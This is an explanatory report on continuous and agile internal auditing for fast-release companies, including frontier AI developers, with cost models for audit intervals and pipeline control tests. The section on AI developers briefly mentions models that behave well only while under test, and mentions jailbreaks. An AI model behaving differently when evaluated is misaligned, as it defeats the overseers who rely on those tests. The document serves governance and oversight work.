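# Continuous and agile internal auditing in organizations with rapid release cycles

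## What internal audit does and why fast releases strain it

An internal audit team, employed or hired by a company, gives the board of directors independent assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that the company's governance, risk management and controls work. The discipline dates from the 1930s, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal auditors have traditionally worked from an annual plan. Software firms, financial technology companies and AI developers change their products many times a year, so an auditor's conclusion may describe a system that has since changed. Auditors have responded by automating their tests and repeating them often (continuous auditing) and by breaking their assignments into short cycles (agile auditing).

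### The basic parts, in one example

At a hypothetical bank, engineers write and update the mobile app. A faulty change could misdirect payments or expose customers' accounts, so the bank requires a second engineer to approve every change before release. Auditors call this approval a control, which means any action or mechanism that keeps a risk within bounds.

Three groups share responsibility for the control. The engineering department, the first line, owns the risk of a bad release and operates the approval step. The bank's technology risk and compliance teams, the second line, write the policy on approvals, help engineers follow it and challenge them when they do not. Internal audit, the third line, neither writes software nor sets the policy, and it reports to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute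 of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, presents this division as the Three Lines Model.

An audit of the approval rule would be an engagement, a single assignment with its own objective (to check whether engineers release only approved changes), scope (the mobile app, January to March), fieldwork and report. The audit plan is the list of engagements for a coming period, traditionally a year, which the chief audit executive, who heads the internal audit function, proposes and the board approves. At this bank, the plan might also include audits of lending, payroll and fraud detection, which would leave auditors less time for the approval engagement.

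### Design and operation

An auditor has to establish whether the approval rule would stop unapproved releases if everyone followed it, and then whether people do follow it. *AS 2201* calls these design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. It is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) standard for external auditors who examine controls over financial reporting at US-listed companies. Under the standard, a control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. Gomez and colleagues use the same two terms for internal audit at AI developers.

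The bank's rule could fail in design even when every record appears to be in order. If the release tool lets engineers approve their own changes, or lets anyone edit the code after approval, engineers could follow the procedure fully and still release an unreviewed change. The rule could also be well designed but fail in operation, if engineers under deadline release first and get approval the next morning.

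To test a control's design, an auditor can interview staff, watch the process and read the documents, often by following one change from first draft to release. To test its operation, the auditor may also re-perform the control, in this case by matching a set of released changes with their approvals and time stamps. The PCAOB ranks re-performance as the strongest of these kinds of evidence and inquiry as the weakest, and does not accept inquiry alone as enough to conclude that a control is effective. A script can do the matching for every change the bank releases, but someone who understands how the bank releases software still has to judge whether the rule is the right one.

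### From risk assessment to follow-up

The traditional cycle begins with a risk assessment. Auditors study the company's strategy and operations, list what could go wrong and rate each risk, commonly by likelihood and impact. They also compile the audit universe, a list of everything they could audit, from whole departments to single systems. The chief audit executive matches the risks to that list, estimates how much staff time is available and drafts an audit plan for the board.

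Each engagement then runs through planning, fieldwork, reporting and follow-up, the four stages that the University of Pittsburgh's audit office gives for a typical audit. In planning, auditors announce the audit, meet the people responsible and discuss its scope and objectives. In fieldwork, they test transactions and check whether controls operate as described. The report typically gives each finding a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and a named owner. In follow-up, auditors look for evidence that the owner has fixed the problem.

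Harvard University's *How long will my audit take?* allows three months for an audit, with four weeks each for planning, fieldwork and compiling the report. Harvard's auditors divide their time among several projects, so an audit takes longer than the work alone would require. The University of Northern Iowa's *How long will the audit take?* gives a range of a few days to several months, depending on scope.

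On Harvard's timetable, the invented bank's board approves the plan in December. Auditors plan the approval engagement in April, spend May testing changes from January through March, and deliver the report at the end of June. If the bank releases 40 changes a week (also an invented figure), engineers release about 520 more between the end of March and the report, and the auditors examine none of them. If the approval tool has also changed, even the conclusion about design applies to a control the bank has retired. The next audit could be a year or more away. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, another 2025 guide, gives once every 12 to 18 months as an example frequency for high-risk areas.

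The PCAOB notes that tests give more evidence when they cover a longer period, and also when they are done closer to the date of the conclusion. An auditor with a fixed number of hours has to trade one against the other, so testing a shorter, more recent period does not solve the problem by itself.

### What the IIA requires of the plan

The profession's rules allow auditors to change the audit plan during the year. Standard 9.4 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which apply to internal auditors worldwide, requires the chief audit executive to base the plan on a documented assessment of the organization's strategies, objectives and risks. The executive must repeat this assessment at least annually. The plan itself must be "dynamic and updated timely" as the business, its risks, systems or controls change, with no set interval for updates. The board must approve the plan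 and any significant change to it.

The IIA separates requirements, which use the word "must", from recommendations, which use "should" or "may". Shorter intervals appear only among the recommendations, under which the audit plan may need an update every six months, every quarter or even every month in a dynamic environment. If a risk needs attention before the next board meeting, the board should hear of the change to the plan immediately and formally approve it as soon as possible. The chief audit executive, the board and senior management should also agree in advance on what counts as a significant change. That agreement is important at a company that ships weekly, because without it every change to the plan raises the question of whether to go back to the board.

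Gomez and colleagues give an example of how quickly a plan can go out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A risk rating from that summer would have needed review by the end of the year.

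Updating the plan sends auditors to the right place. It does not make an engagement any faster or the evidence any fresher.

### Continuous auditing, continuous monitoring and agile auditing

These methods address separate problems, but their names are similar enough to cause confusion, and companies sometimes treat them as stages of one program.

Continuous auditing is internal audit's own ongoing assessment of risks and controls, using automated tests. It addresses the problem of stale evidence. The IIA observes that auditors often test controls on a cycle, perhaps months after the activity took place. At the bank, internal audit could run a script every night that compares the day's releases with the approval records and lists any that lacked prior approval. The evidence would be a day old and would cover every change instead of a sample. Auditors have built such systems for decades. Even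 a monthly test can count as continuous if it suits the risk and the business process.

Continuous monitoring is management's ongoing check that its own controls work. The bank's head of engineering might run almost the same script as the internal auditors, but each group owns its own results and uses them differently. Engineering managers use theirs to run the department and can correct a bad release within the hour, while auditors use theirs to tell the board how far it can trust engineering. The IIA warns auditors against taking ownership of management's monitoring, which may impair their independence and objectivity. It also recommends that auditors should do more testing where managers monitor little, and may scale back duplicate tests where managers monitor thoroughly. Before relying on management's monitoring, auditors can review the anomalies it has detected, what managers did about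 them, and the security and change controls over the monitoring itself.

Agile auditing divides audit work into sprints, usually one to four weeks long, and the team reprioritizes its task list as it learns. The approach, which auditors adapted from software development, is a remedy for slow engagements. Instead of writing one report after 12 weeks, the bank's auditors might spend two weeks on emergency changes alone, tell the engineers what they found, and then decide what to examine next.

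None of these can replace another. The nightly script can detect a missing approval but not whether the approver read the code. Finding that out takes an audit engagement, which traditionally lasts three months. A sprint produces an answer in two weeks, but the evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the sprint ends. The engineers' monitoring, however good, does not give the board an independent view.

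### How fast companies now release

The strain this puts on an audit function depends on how often the product changes. For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues use a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, which they credit to a 2024 publication by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A three-month engagement just fits inside that interval.

It no longer fits the pace of late 2026. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between the start of the year and September 22. Together, the two companies released one about every 19 days, with Anthropic averaging about one every 33 days and OpenAI one every 44. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

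Other developers release models at a similar pace. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new or updated models in a single week at the start of September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that all of them were speeding up, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. When Google later released Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, said the company was continuing to accelerate its release cadence.

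Part of the drop from 110 days could come from the counting, because a journalist's "flagship" may not match what Epoch AI counted as a major release. The pace is also uneven within companies. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) pointed out that those were Google's quicker, cheaper models, and that the flagship promised for June had still not been released in early September. Even so, a 12-week engagement at Anthropic would now span two or three releases. The interval may shrink further, because AI does a growing part of the development work. 新智元 cites an Anthropic report in which the share of AI research and development that Claude could lead independently rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

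Products that software firms build on these models change as quickly as the models do. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, showing that AI models in use have a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. The firms' own code can change even faster, because a team with an automated release pipeline to build, test, approve and deploy changes can release many times a day.

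Not every control ages at that speed. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behavior decays fastest, and that findings about board oversight and decision rights last longest because companies seldom change those structures. They reasoned this rather than measured it, but it fits the bank, which could rewrite its app every week and keep the same approval rule for years. The evidence that people still follow the rule would go stale first.

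### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that companies building the most advanced general-purpose models should have internal auditors. He uses "internal audit" to mean the corporate function that reports to the board, while AI researchers often use it more loosely for any check that a company carries out on itself.

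The argument for internal audit is that a board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive members work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are. This information gap matters more than usual at a frontier AI developer, because dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and methods for assessing the risks are immature.

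Schuett expects internal auditors to find risk management practices that do not work. A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead if they omit a capability, if laboratory results do not carry over to real use, if the people running the tests want to ship the model, or if the model behaves well only while under test. Auditors could examine how the developer chooses its tests and challenge favorable readings of the results. They could also verify that the developer follows its safety framework, the published policy by which it assesses and manages severe risks. Such frameworks include commitments to pause if safeguards fall short. A pause is very expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

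Auditors would also give the board a source of information that does not pass through management, and give whistleblowers a contact they could trust. Schuett cites the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when directors who reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information dismissed him, then resigned after a backlash. Schuett grants that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

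The evidence for these benefits comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies don't prove that internal audit causes the improvements, and nobody could study the effect at frontier AI developers because none of them seemed to have the function when Schuett reviewed public information for the 2024 version of the article. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence of assurance beyond tests of particular models and security certifications. They do point to some regulatory pressure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to allocate responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the work.

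Schuett concedes that internal audit has limits. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence an audit function that is independent on paper, so Schuett also wants external auditors and independent red teams (specialists who attack a model to expose its weaknesses). The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to find fault. Auditing has traditionally focused on finance, and few candidates know both auditing and AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. A weak team might even do harm by falsely reassuring the board.

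The remaining concession is that audits cause friction. Executives and researchers may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic, and an audit can hold up a decision. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and Schuett estimates that a serious audit finding could have added weeks or months. In Schuett's view, such a delay would have served society and perhaps the developer too, since rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument was easier to make when a developer spent half a year preparing a release. When a developer releases a new flagship model every month or so, a delay of several weeks can push one release into the next, which gives executives more reason to limit auditors' involvement. Audits that take less of the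 engineers' time and reach conclusions sooner would weaken this objection, but they would not address capture and would probably make skilled auditors harder to find.

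## Deciding how often to audit

A chief audit executive has to set two frequencies. Planning frequency is how often the executive revises the audit plan, and execution frequency is how often auditors test a given area or control. One can change without the other. The bank in the earlier example could revise its plan every month and still test the approval rule once a year, if more pressing work kept taking priority. It could also keep the same plan all year while a script tests the rule every night.

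### Revising the plan

In a December 2025 paper that covers how often AI developers should revise audit plans and how often they should audit, Gomez and colleagues judge that revising a plan takes much less effort than auditing more often. A revision mostly takes up the chief audit executive's time, while an extra engagement needs a whole team and the cooperation of the people it audits. A revision also needs less evidence. The IIA points out that summary information may be enough to redirect staff, whereas testing controls takes detailed records.

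In Gomez and colleagues' invented sample plan for an AI developer, a single engagement takes 80 to 100 days of work. If revising the plan took five days (also an invented figure), doing so quarterly rather than annually would add 15 days of work a year. Repeating one 100-day engagement quarterly instead of annually would add 300.

The simplest option is an annual plan that stays fixed until the next one. It satisfies the IIA only if the company's risks stay the same all year. Gomez and colleagues consider it too slow for frontier AI but useful as a baseline, because comparing risk ratings from one year to the next shows how much they changed.

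Under an annual plan with periodic updates, the company keeps its yearly budget and schedule, but the executive and the audit committee review the list of planned audits on set dates, such as every quarter. They decide whether the planned audits still make sense, whether a new risk needs an unscheduled audit, and whether to reassign staff. Gomez and colleagues consider this the least an AI developer should do, and a good fit for one setting up its first audit function.

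A rolling plan has no set dates. Auditors monitor the company's risks continuously and reorder the list of planned audits whenever a rating changes. This is the fastest way to respond, but it takes more staff and a reliable flow of information about risks, so Gomez and colleagues think it most feasible for well-resourced functions. They do not discuss the risk that an area that always ranks just below those chosen might never be audited. To prevent this, a rolling plan needs a maximum time between audits for every area.

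Monthly updates to the audit plan seem better than quarterly ones for a developer that releases a flagship model about every month. At five days per update, they would take 40 more days a year, which is at most half the work of a single engagement, and they would keep the plan no more than about one release behind.

### Four ways to schedule the audits themselves

Execution is harder, because every additional audit takes time from the auditors and from the people they audit. Gomez and colleagues compare four options.

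Organizations across industries typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months, and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. This schedule tells teams when to expect auditors and keeps the workload sustainable, but an AI developer can change a lot in a year. The computing power used to train notable models doubles roughly every six months, and Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth like that creates new teams and reporting lines, and people in them may not follow procedures that an earlier audit found sound.

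Half-yearly or quarterly audits shorten the time a failure can persist. Gomez and colleagues found few documented examples, even in high-risk industries, because each round requires more interviews, document requests, walkthroughs and follow-up. At an AI developer, much of this burden would fall on the safety and engineering teams whose work the audit is meant to protect. The paper therefore recommends such frequent audits only for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious event, such as a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or a model crossing a threshold in the developer's own tests. Auditors can then check over several rounds whether a fix has lasted.

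Auditors might start an unscheduled, or ad hoc, review after someone discovers a new class of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), after an anomaly in the logs, or after managers deploy a model without the required safety approvals. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is longer than the average gap of 33 days between Anthropic's flagship releases this year. It gives only limited assurance, a weaker conclusion drawn from less evidence, and can burden a team that is already dealing with an incident.

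Continuous auditing gives the freshest evidence and disturbs engineers least, since automated tests collect the logs that auditors would otherwise have to request. Gomez and colleagues also call it the most technically demanding and least mature option. It requires money up front, engineers to maintain it, digital skills that audit teams often lack, and secure handling of large volumes of sensitive data. Someone also has to check the automated tests. They recommend continuous auditing as a complement to periodic audits.

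How often to audit an area depends on how quickly findings there lose their value. According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about models lose value fastest, because attackers keep looking for new ways around a model's safeguards, and findings about governance lose value slowest. Findings about systems, such as monitoring and incident response, fall in between because those systems change mainly when engineers decide to change them. The paper therefore assigns annual audits to governance and stable systems, more frequent audits to models and the fastest-changing system controls, and continuous tests to system controls and some technical signals close to the model.

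These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper's own evidence casts doubt on the rating for governance findings. A company that doubles its staff in a year probably also changes who makes some decisions, so governance findings may go out of date sooner there than at a settled bank. Findings that stay accurate for longer can also be less useful. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An audit of the documents alone could have stayed accurate for years and missed the problem.

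A developer could replace the ratings with data. Each time auditors repeat a test, they could record whether the previous conclusion still held, and after enough repeats they would have a failure rate for each kind of control.

### How a conclusion goes stale

Suppose auditors confirm that a control works, and each later release has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking it. The chance that the control is still intact after n releases is 0.99^n. That is about 59 percent after a year of weekly releases (n = 52) and about 3 percent after a year of daily releases (n = 365). The chance falls below half after 69 releases, which takes 16 months at the weekly pace and ten weeks at the daily one.

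The risk per release matters as much as the pace of releases. The invented bank made about 520 releases between the last change its auditors tested and the day they delivered their report. If only one release in 1,000 broke the approval rule, the rule would again have about a 59 percent chance of being intact on that day.

Real releases vary in risk. A rewrite of the approval tool is far more likely to break the approval rule than a new button color is. A team that moves from weekly to daily releases may also be shipping the same work in smaller pieces. If each daily release carried a seventh of the risk of a weekly one, the total risk per week would barely change. Auditors therefore need to know which changes can affect a control, as well as how many changes there are.

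### Balancing the cost of tests against undetected failures

Testing more often costs more but shortens the time that failures go undetected. Engineers have studied this trade-off since at least the 1950s for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a safety valve. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) reviews a 1960 model by Barlow and Hunter that adds a fixed cost for each inspection to a penalty for each unit of time a failure goes undetected. A simple version of this model works for audits.

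Let C be the cost of one test, r the average number of times a year the control fails, D the harm per year while a failure goes undetected, and T the interval between tests, in years. Testing every T years costs C/T a year. If a failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, it lasts half the interval on average before the next test finds it, a step that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses. With r failures a year, the expected harm is r × D × T/2. The total yearly cost is therefore

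C/T + rDT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−C/T² + rD/2 = 0, which gives T = √(2C / (rD))

Suppose a test by an audit team costs $50,000, a failure occurs once every two years (r = 0.5), and each year that a failure goes undetected causes $4 million of harm. The best interval between tests is then the square root of 0.05, or 0.224 years, about 82 days. The table compares this interval with some ordinary schedules.

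| Interval | Tests per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |
| One quarter | $200,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| 82 days | $224,000 | $224,000 | $447,000 |
| One month | $600,000 | $83,000 | $683,000 |
| One week | $2,600,000 | $19,000 | $2,619,000 |

The best audit interval is the one at which the company's spending on tests equals its expected losses from failures. Computer scientists use the same rule to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that waste is lowest when the time saving progress takes equals the time expected to be lost to errors.

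Rough estimates are good enough for ordinary controls because the total cost changes little near the minimum. Quarterly tests cost about $3,000 a year more than the ideal, and doubling or halving the ideal interval adds about 25 percent. The ideal interval varies with the inverse square root of the failure rate, so overestimating that rate fourfold would halve the interval and add the same 25 percent.

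If a script cuts the cost of a test from $50,000 to $500, the best interval between tests falls to about 8 days. Cutting the cost by a factor of 100 justifies testing ten times as often, and the total yearly cost falls to about $45,000. The $500 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the script, on which the company should spend no more than the roughly $400,000 a year it saves.

### Where the formula misleads

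According to Munford, models of this kind assume that only an inspection reveals a failure, that inspections do no damage, take no time and are always correct, and that a failed system stays failed until someone repairs it. The simple formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and low enough for failures to be rare between tests, that repair is immediate, and that harm builds up at a steady rate. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes that the failure rate can be hard to estimate for a real system, and treats the result as a starting point for trying different intervals.

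Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting a failure, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval in the example drops from 82 days to 47. This adjustment works only if a later test can catch what an earlier one missed. A script that never checks whether engineers approved their own changes will miss that failure however often it runs. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can err and take time.

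Delay after the test also costs money. If a finding takes 12 weeks to reach someone who can repair the control, every failure lasts 12 weeks longer, no matter how often the control is tested. In the example, this adds about $460,000 a year, more than the cost of the tests and the other expected harm combined.

Auditors also may not know when a control broke. Munford proposed a second cost model for factories that have to scrap or rework everything made since the last good inspection. The same model fits a bank that has to recheck every release since its last clean test. If the $4 million a year applied to the whole interval instead of half of it on average, the best interval would be 58 days.

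Rare catastrophic harm is a more serious problem. Munford shows how to fit emergency equipment into the model. A broken fire extinguisher does no harm until there is a fire, so its D is the damage from an unfought fire multiplied by the yearly chance of a fire. By the same reasoning, a $10 billion disaster that strikes an unprotected company once every 2,500 years has a D of $4 million. The formula then gives an audit interval of 82 days, the same as for a steady loss of $4 million a year. A company could survive the steady loss but perhaps not the disaster, and finding the broken control afterwards would not undo the damage. No one could tell from experience whether the disaster would strike once in 2,500 years or once in 250, and the higher frequency would shorten the interval to 26 days. If most of the damage would fall on outsiders, the company may leave that damage out of D.

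An alternative is to limit the probability that the control is broken when someone needs it. Nakagawa (1980) does this for a standby electric generator, scheduling checks often enough to keep the probability that it has failed below a set limit. With the invented rate of one failure every two years, that probability reaches about 11 percent just before each test on the 82-day schedule. Keeping it below 1 percent would take a test every seven days, and keeping it below 0.1 percent would take more than one a day, which would require automation. The board would still have to decide what probability it could accept, but it would not need to estimate the cost of a catastrophe.

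This method still needs a failure rate. When nobody knows how failures are distributed over time, a planner can choose the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Munford describes a 1961 solution by Derman that requires only an upper limit on how long the system can last, and *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers another for an unknown probability of failure. For accounting errors, *Optimal Timing of Account Audits in Internal Control* (Morey and Dittman, 1986) calculates the minimum audit frequency from how much accumulated error managers can tolerate and how sure they want to be of staying below that limit. This suits errors that build up gradually, but it is less useful when a single release could remove a vital safeguard. In that case, testing before release is safer.

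### What should trigger a test

Auditors can schedule tests by time, but they can also start one after a certain number of changes or when a particular event occurs.

Pathak, Chaouch and Sriram (2005), in *Minimizing Cost of Continuous Audit*, compared time and count as triggers for database audits. Earlier work had judged such strategies by how many errors entered the database. Pathak and colleagues found no serious study of whether continuous audits made economic sense, so they derived expressions for the long-run average cost of each strategy. They treat the process as starting afresh at certain points, so the long-run average cost is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length. A company can make the same comparison by estimating what it spends and loses between audits.

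Neither a fixed number of days nor a fixed number of releases remains the best audit interval when the pace of releases changes. For the $50,000 test with a 1 percent risk per release, the best interval is 80 days, or about 11 releases, if the team releases once a week. If it releases once a day, the best interval is 30 days, or 30 releases. A team that moves from weekly to daily releases without resetting its trigger will therefore test too seldom if it tests every 80 days, and too often if it tests every 11 releases.

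A calendar trigger is best for controls that weaken with time whether or not the product changes. For example, former employees keep access they no longer need, and reviewers grow careless. The schedule works well when it follows the timing of the process. The IIA suggests checking for duplicate payments daily, testing payroll every pay period, and testing purchase cards monthly, once the statements arrive. It also advises auditors to consider how long the automated tools take to set up.

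When audit dates are predictable, people can behave well only when they expect an audit. Engineers who know that auditors always examine March can get every approval in order that month and hold risky changes until April. Random dates with the same average interval remove most of this advantage but make staff harder to schedule.

Scheduling tests by the number of changes works best where the changes themselves cause the harm, as in the approval example. Tests then become more frequent before a big launch and rarer in a quiet month. The IIA similarly suggests checking automated controls in step with the IT release cycle, but it describes changes to these controls as infrequent, which may not be true at a company that releases daily. Engineers can keep the count down by bundling many changes into one release, or by altering the product through settings that nobody counts as a release. To counter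 this, auditors can take the count directly from the release pipeline, include changes to settings, and give more weight to changes that affect the control.

Event triggers work best when risk rises suddenly and leaves a visible sign. The IIA recommends indicators that can start an engagement, or an immediate walkthrough if risk in an area has risen sharply without a good explanation. *Fraud Prevention using Automated Audit Systems* (Mulani and Zhang, 2014) gives the example of a user who makes far more queries or transactions than usual. But a control can fail without producing an event, so auditors cannot rely on event triggers alone.

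Event-triggered auditing is also the easiest to game, because someone has to decide what counts as an event. A manager can classify an incident as minor, or a team can keep a measurement just below the threshold. Mulani and Zhang observe that a fraud often takes a series of false entries, and that each early entry may be too small to cause a loss or raise an alert. They also note that earlier models of audit timing, including Morey and Dittman's, assumed that errors were honest and occurred at some rate. Someone acting deliberately can adapt to the audit schedule. Auditors can make this harder by setting the thresholds themselves, keeping some confidential, and reading the underlying records as well as the incidents that managers report.

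Each trigger misses different problems, so it makes sense to combine them and test on whichever comes first. The invented bank, with its 40 releases a week, could test the approval rule after every 100 releases, which is normally every two and a half weeks. In a quiet period, it would instead test on a random date no more than 30 days after the last test. Any change to the approval tool, or an unexplained rise in emergency releases, would prompt a test the same day.

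## Automating tests of controls in a release pipeline

A script can make frequent tests practical, but someone still has to choose the control, find the records and write the script. The IIA divides this work into five steps: setting a strategy, choosing technology, getting data, building indicators (the tests and measurements) and reporting the results. Auditors can change the order to suit their company.

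The invented bank could start with its approval rule and add a requirement that every change also pass automated software tests before the release pipeline deploys it to production, the live system that customers use.

### Strategy: what to automate

The auditor first decides which controls to test automatically. The IIA recommends starting with the most critical business systems and using a few tests tied to broad objectives, such as proper authorization, rather than automating every step of an existing audit program. The approval rule is a good first choice for the bank because it applies to every release and leaves a record each time.

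A common mistake is to expect results too soon. Automated tests need continual access to live systems and may take years of investment, so the IIA suggests first getting the support of the board and senior management, and phasing the work over two or more years. Another is to automate the test of a badly designed control. Walker (2015), in *Continuous IT System Auditing*, quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as warning that monitoring weak controls can create a false sense of security. The bank's auditors should therefore check by hand that the approval rule is sound before they write a script to test whether people follow it.

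Auditors also have to estimate how much of their work a computer can do. The best-known case is Siemens, the German industrial company. According to Walker, an audit of its SAP system, which runs much of the company's accounting and purchasing, took almost 70 person-days. Siemens estimated that it could audit each site only once every two years, too seldom for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on financial controls. Its auditors were told to find a solution without adding staff.

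*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018, a reprint of a 2006 article) describes the pilot that followed in Siemens's US internal IT audit department. To save money and time, the team stayed close to the existing audit program. But many procedures mixed steps that a computer could follow with steps that needed an auditor's judgment, so the team had to redesign some of them. Its main conclusion was that people grossly underestimate how much of an audit can be written as formal rules.

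Walker reports that Siemens first expected to automate 25 percent of its audit actions and later found that it could automate 68 percent. *The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing* (Vasarhelyi, 2011), a set of slides by one of the researchers on the pilot, estimates more cautiously that software could monitor 20 to 40 percent of controls with fixed rules, and that auditors might be able to convert another 20 to 40 percent. Walker's account is second-hand and counts actions rather than controls, but 68 percent is within the slides' combined range of 40 to 80 percent. Both sources suggest that much of the gain came from rewriting the procedures.

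The remaining work depends on judgment, such as deciding whether the second engineer understood a change. A release pipeline may still be easier to audit than SAP, which the slides call "very opaque", because a pipeline normally records each step with a time and a version number.

### Technology: inside the system or beside it

Auditors next decide where to run the test. They can put their own code inside the system they audit, or copy its records and test them elsewhere.

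Groomer and Murthy (2018) propose the first approach, embedded audit modules, in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, first published in 1989. These modules are sections of code built into a company's application programs that continuously capture information that matters to auditors. Groomer and Murthy demonstrated the idea on a relational database, which stores data in linked tables, and built an interface for auditors to read the captured information.

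An embedded module can capture an event as it happens, including details that the system would never log. In a release pipeline, it could be an extra step that saves a copy of the approval at deployment. But the module shares the system's computing power and has to keep working every time the surrounding code is rewritten. The engineers who maintain the pipeline could also disable the step, by accident or on purpose. If auditors let the step block releases, they would be operating a control they are supposed to judge independently.

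AT&T, the American telephone company, chose the second approach. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; originally a 1991 article) describes the Continuous Process Auditing System, which AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, developed for the internal auditors. The auditors had identified the company's large computer systems as a potentially very large risk, according to *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996). Every day the system sent copies of key management reports over a network to a separate audit workstation, where software extracted the figures into a database, compared them with standards and raised an alarm when a figure crossed a limit. Auditors could start from a flowchart of the whole billing process and open more detailed charts to find where a problem had occurred.

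The 2011 slides reproduce a screen dated April 1, 1989, that plots the share of accounts billed successfully on 13 days. The share was at least 95 percent on ten days but fell to 23 percent on the worst. An auditor who saw only the 89 percent average, and not the daily figures, would have had little idea how badly billing had failed.

Vasarhelyi explains that the team began with reports because software probes inside a large system can slow it down, and engineers should install them when they are already making major changes to it. AT&T planned to measure from outside first and add embedded modules later so that auditors could see much more. As a compromise, the paper suggests that auditors copy the records a database already keeps for backup and recovery and analyze them on their own machine.

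Siemens also kept its tests outside, running its pilot as an independent system on top of the company's own software with read-only access. This is also the better starting point for the bank, because read-only access cannot break a release and engineers cannot switch off a script that runs on the auditors' own server. The engineers can still cut off or alter the records it reads. Auditors should consider embedding code only for evidence that the pipeline does not already record, and they could ask the engineers to record it instead.

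A separate script still needs maintenance. Compact's *Continuous control monitoring* notes that a company that changes a process also has to adjust any software robot that tests it, which takes time from a specialized development team. At a company that releases weekly, auditors should budget for this work from the start. The IIA recommends that auditors look at what the company already uses before they buy new tools. The bank's pipeline probably has a reporting interface that a short script could query.

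### Data: which records the test needs

For the approval test, the auditors need records from five places.

| Record | Fields | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Deployment number, system, version, start time, account that started it | Lists what went live, and when |
| Code history | Version, changes in it, every author | Identifies whose work went live |
| Approval records | Version approved, approver, decision, time | Shows who approved what, and when |
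| Test records | Version tested, required tests, results, finish times | Shows whether the version passed before deployment |
| Staff directory | Person behind each account | Detects an engineer using a second account to approve their own change |

The test depends on the version field changing whenever the software does. The field should therefore be a hash, a short code computed from the software's contents. If the bank identifies releases only by a name such as "April update", an engineer could edit the software after approval and the records would still match.

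The auditors decide how often to copy each record, in what format and with whose permission. One audit manager quoted by Walker said the biggest challenge was the time it took to get data from the IT department. An automatic feed removes this wait, but the auditors then hold sensitive records, which the IIA says they must protect at least as well as the live system does.

Old records may also be gone when auditors ask for them. NIST guidelines that Walker reproduces suggest keeping logs for only one to two weeks on low-impact systems and for three to twelve months on high-impact ones. An auditor who arrives in May to test January's releases might find that the logs have been deleted. Copying the logs nightly to the auditors' own storage solves this for future releases.

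The most serious problem is a log that leaves something out. The test starts from the deployment log, so a change that someone makes directly on a production server, without using the pipeline, will never appear in the results. The IIA tells auditors to find out who can change or delete data, when someone last updated it and whether it agrees with other sources. For the bank, this could mean five checks:

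- Compare the version running on each production server with the last deployment in the log. A mismatch means that someone changed the server without the pipeline or that the log is missing an entry.
- Compare the log with the hosting provider's own record of changes to production. This can reveal a change that someone made and reversed between two checks of the servers.
- Look for gaps in the deployment numbers, if the pipeline assigns them in sequence.
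- Count the records in the source system and in the auditors' copy, in case the transfer failed partway.
- List everyone who can deploy without the pipeline or edit its log.

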